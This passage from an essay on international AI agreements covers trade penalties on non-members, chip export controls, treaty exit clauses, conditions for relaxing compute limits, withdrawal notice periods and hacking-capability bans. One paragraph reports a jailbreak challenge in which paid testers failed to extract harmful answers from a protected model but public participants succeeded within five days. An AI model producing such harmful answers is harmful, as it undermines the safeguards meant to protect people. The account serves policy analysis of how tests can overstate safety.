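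Signatories can also penalize countries that stay out. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, barred parties from trading those chemicals with countries that had not joined. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. An AI agreement could similarly restrict sales of advanced chips and cloud computing to non-members. This works only while members control the supply, and a country that already has enough chips may prefer to go without new purchases than join. A company that publishes its models' weights is harder to pressure, since a signatory can't easily stop its citizens from downloading them.

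Amodei would also respond to competition from China by restricting its access to chips, and he supports three American bills meant to do this. Export controls could slow a country outside the agreement, but they would give China no reason to sign if the United States kept them in place whatever China did. To encourage countries to sign, the controls would have to loosen for those that joined and accepted inspections.

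### How an agreement should end

Before they agree to join, states will want to know how they can leave. Finke examined how earlier agreements on weapons and the environment end. None sets specific conditions for ending once its purpose is achieved. Their terms mostly cover how an unhappy party may leave, often by giving notice and citing extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though some states still do not accept that it has left.

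Under the general law of treaties, a party to an agreement without an exit clause can usually leave only if all the others consent. A government that expects to change its mind about AI may refuse to sign on those terms. Finke considers several conditions for relaxing a limit on computing power.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Everybody can tell when it arrives | Developers can prepare to resume at once, even if the danger remains |
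| No serious AI incidents | Parties can measure past harm | Someone could cause incidents to prolong the limit, and weaker models are poor evidence about stronger ones |
| Enough progress on safety | It concerns the danger itself | Experts may disagree about what is enough |
| A joint international AI project | It removes the race between companies | A state whose membership is required could block any relaxation |

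A safety test can also make a model seem safer than it is. Finke describes one in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none got answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose better conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. A party could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

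The four months are based on how long it takes to build a data centre. Finke imagines that a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leading signatories and starts building. The fastest anyone has built a frontier facility so far is about four months, so signatories that leave when construction starts would still have time to stay ahead. If no outside state could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

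That reasoning doesn't apply to a ban on one capability. A party that already has a strong general model could add hacking skill in days or weeks, without building anything. The notice period would then mainly give the other signatories time to repair their software or prepare their own response. A longer period would protect them better but make it harder for a state to react to a hostile outsider. One compromise would be to let the withdrawing party begin defensive work at once, but keep inspectors on its sites until the notice runs out.

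A known end date also weakens the agreement as that date approaches. In the repeated version of the example, parties comply because breaking the agreement would lose them future cooperation. In the final year there is no future cooperation to lose, so only the penalty deters them. A signatory could also spend that year collecting attack programs and designing practice tasks, then start training on the first day after the ban. The draft clause on intrusions has this weakness because it lapses after three years unless a majority renews it. The parties could reduce the problem by voting on renewal a year early and by keeping penalties for earlier breaches enforceable after the ban ends.

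Finke suggests that a limit defined by capability might not need conditions for relaxing it, if it captured the danger accurately. That seems right for help with biological weapons, which no legitimate customer needs, and the convention against those weapons has no end date either. But a ban on hacking capabilities deprives defenders of something useful for as long as it lasts. The parties could agree to reconsider that ban early if an independent tester found that a model anyone can download had crossed the threshold.
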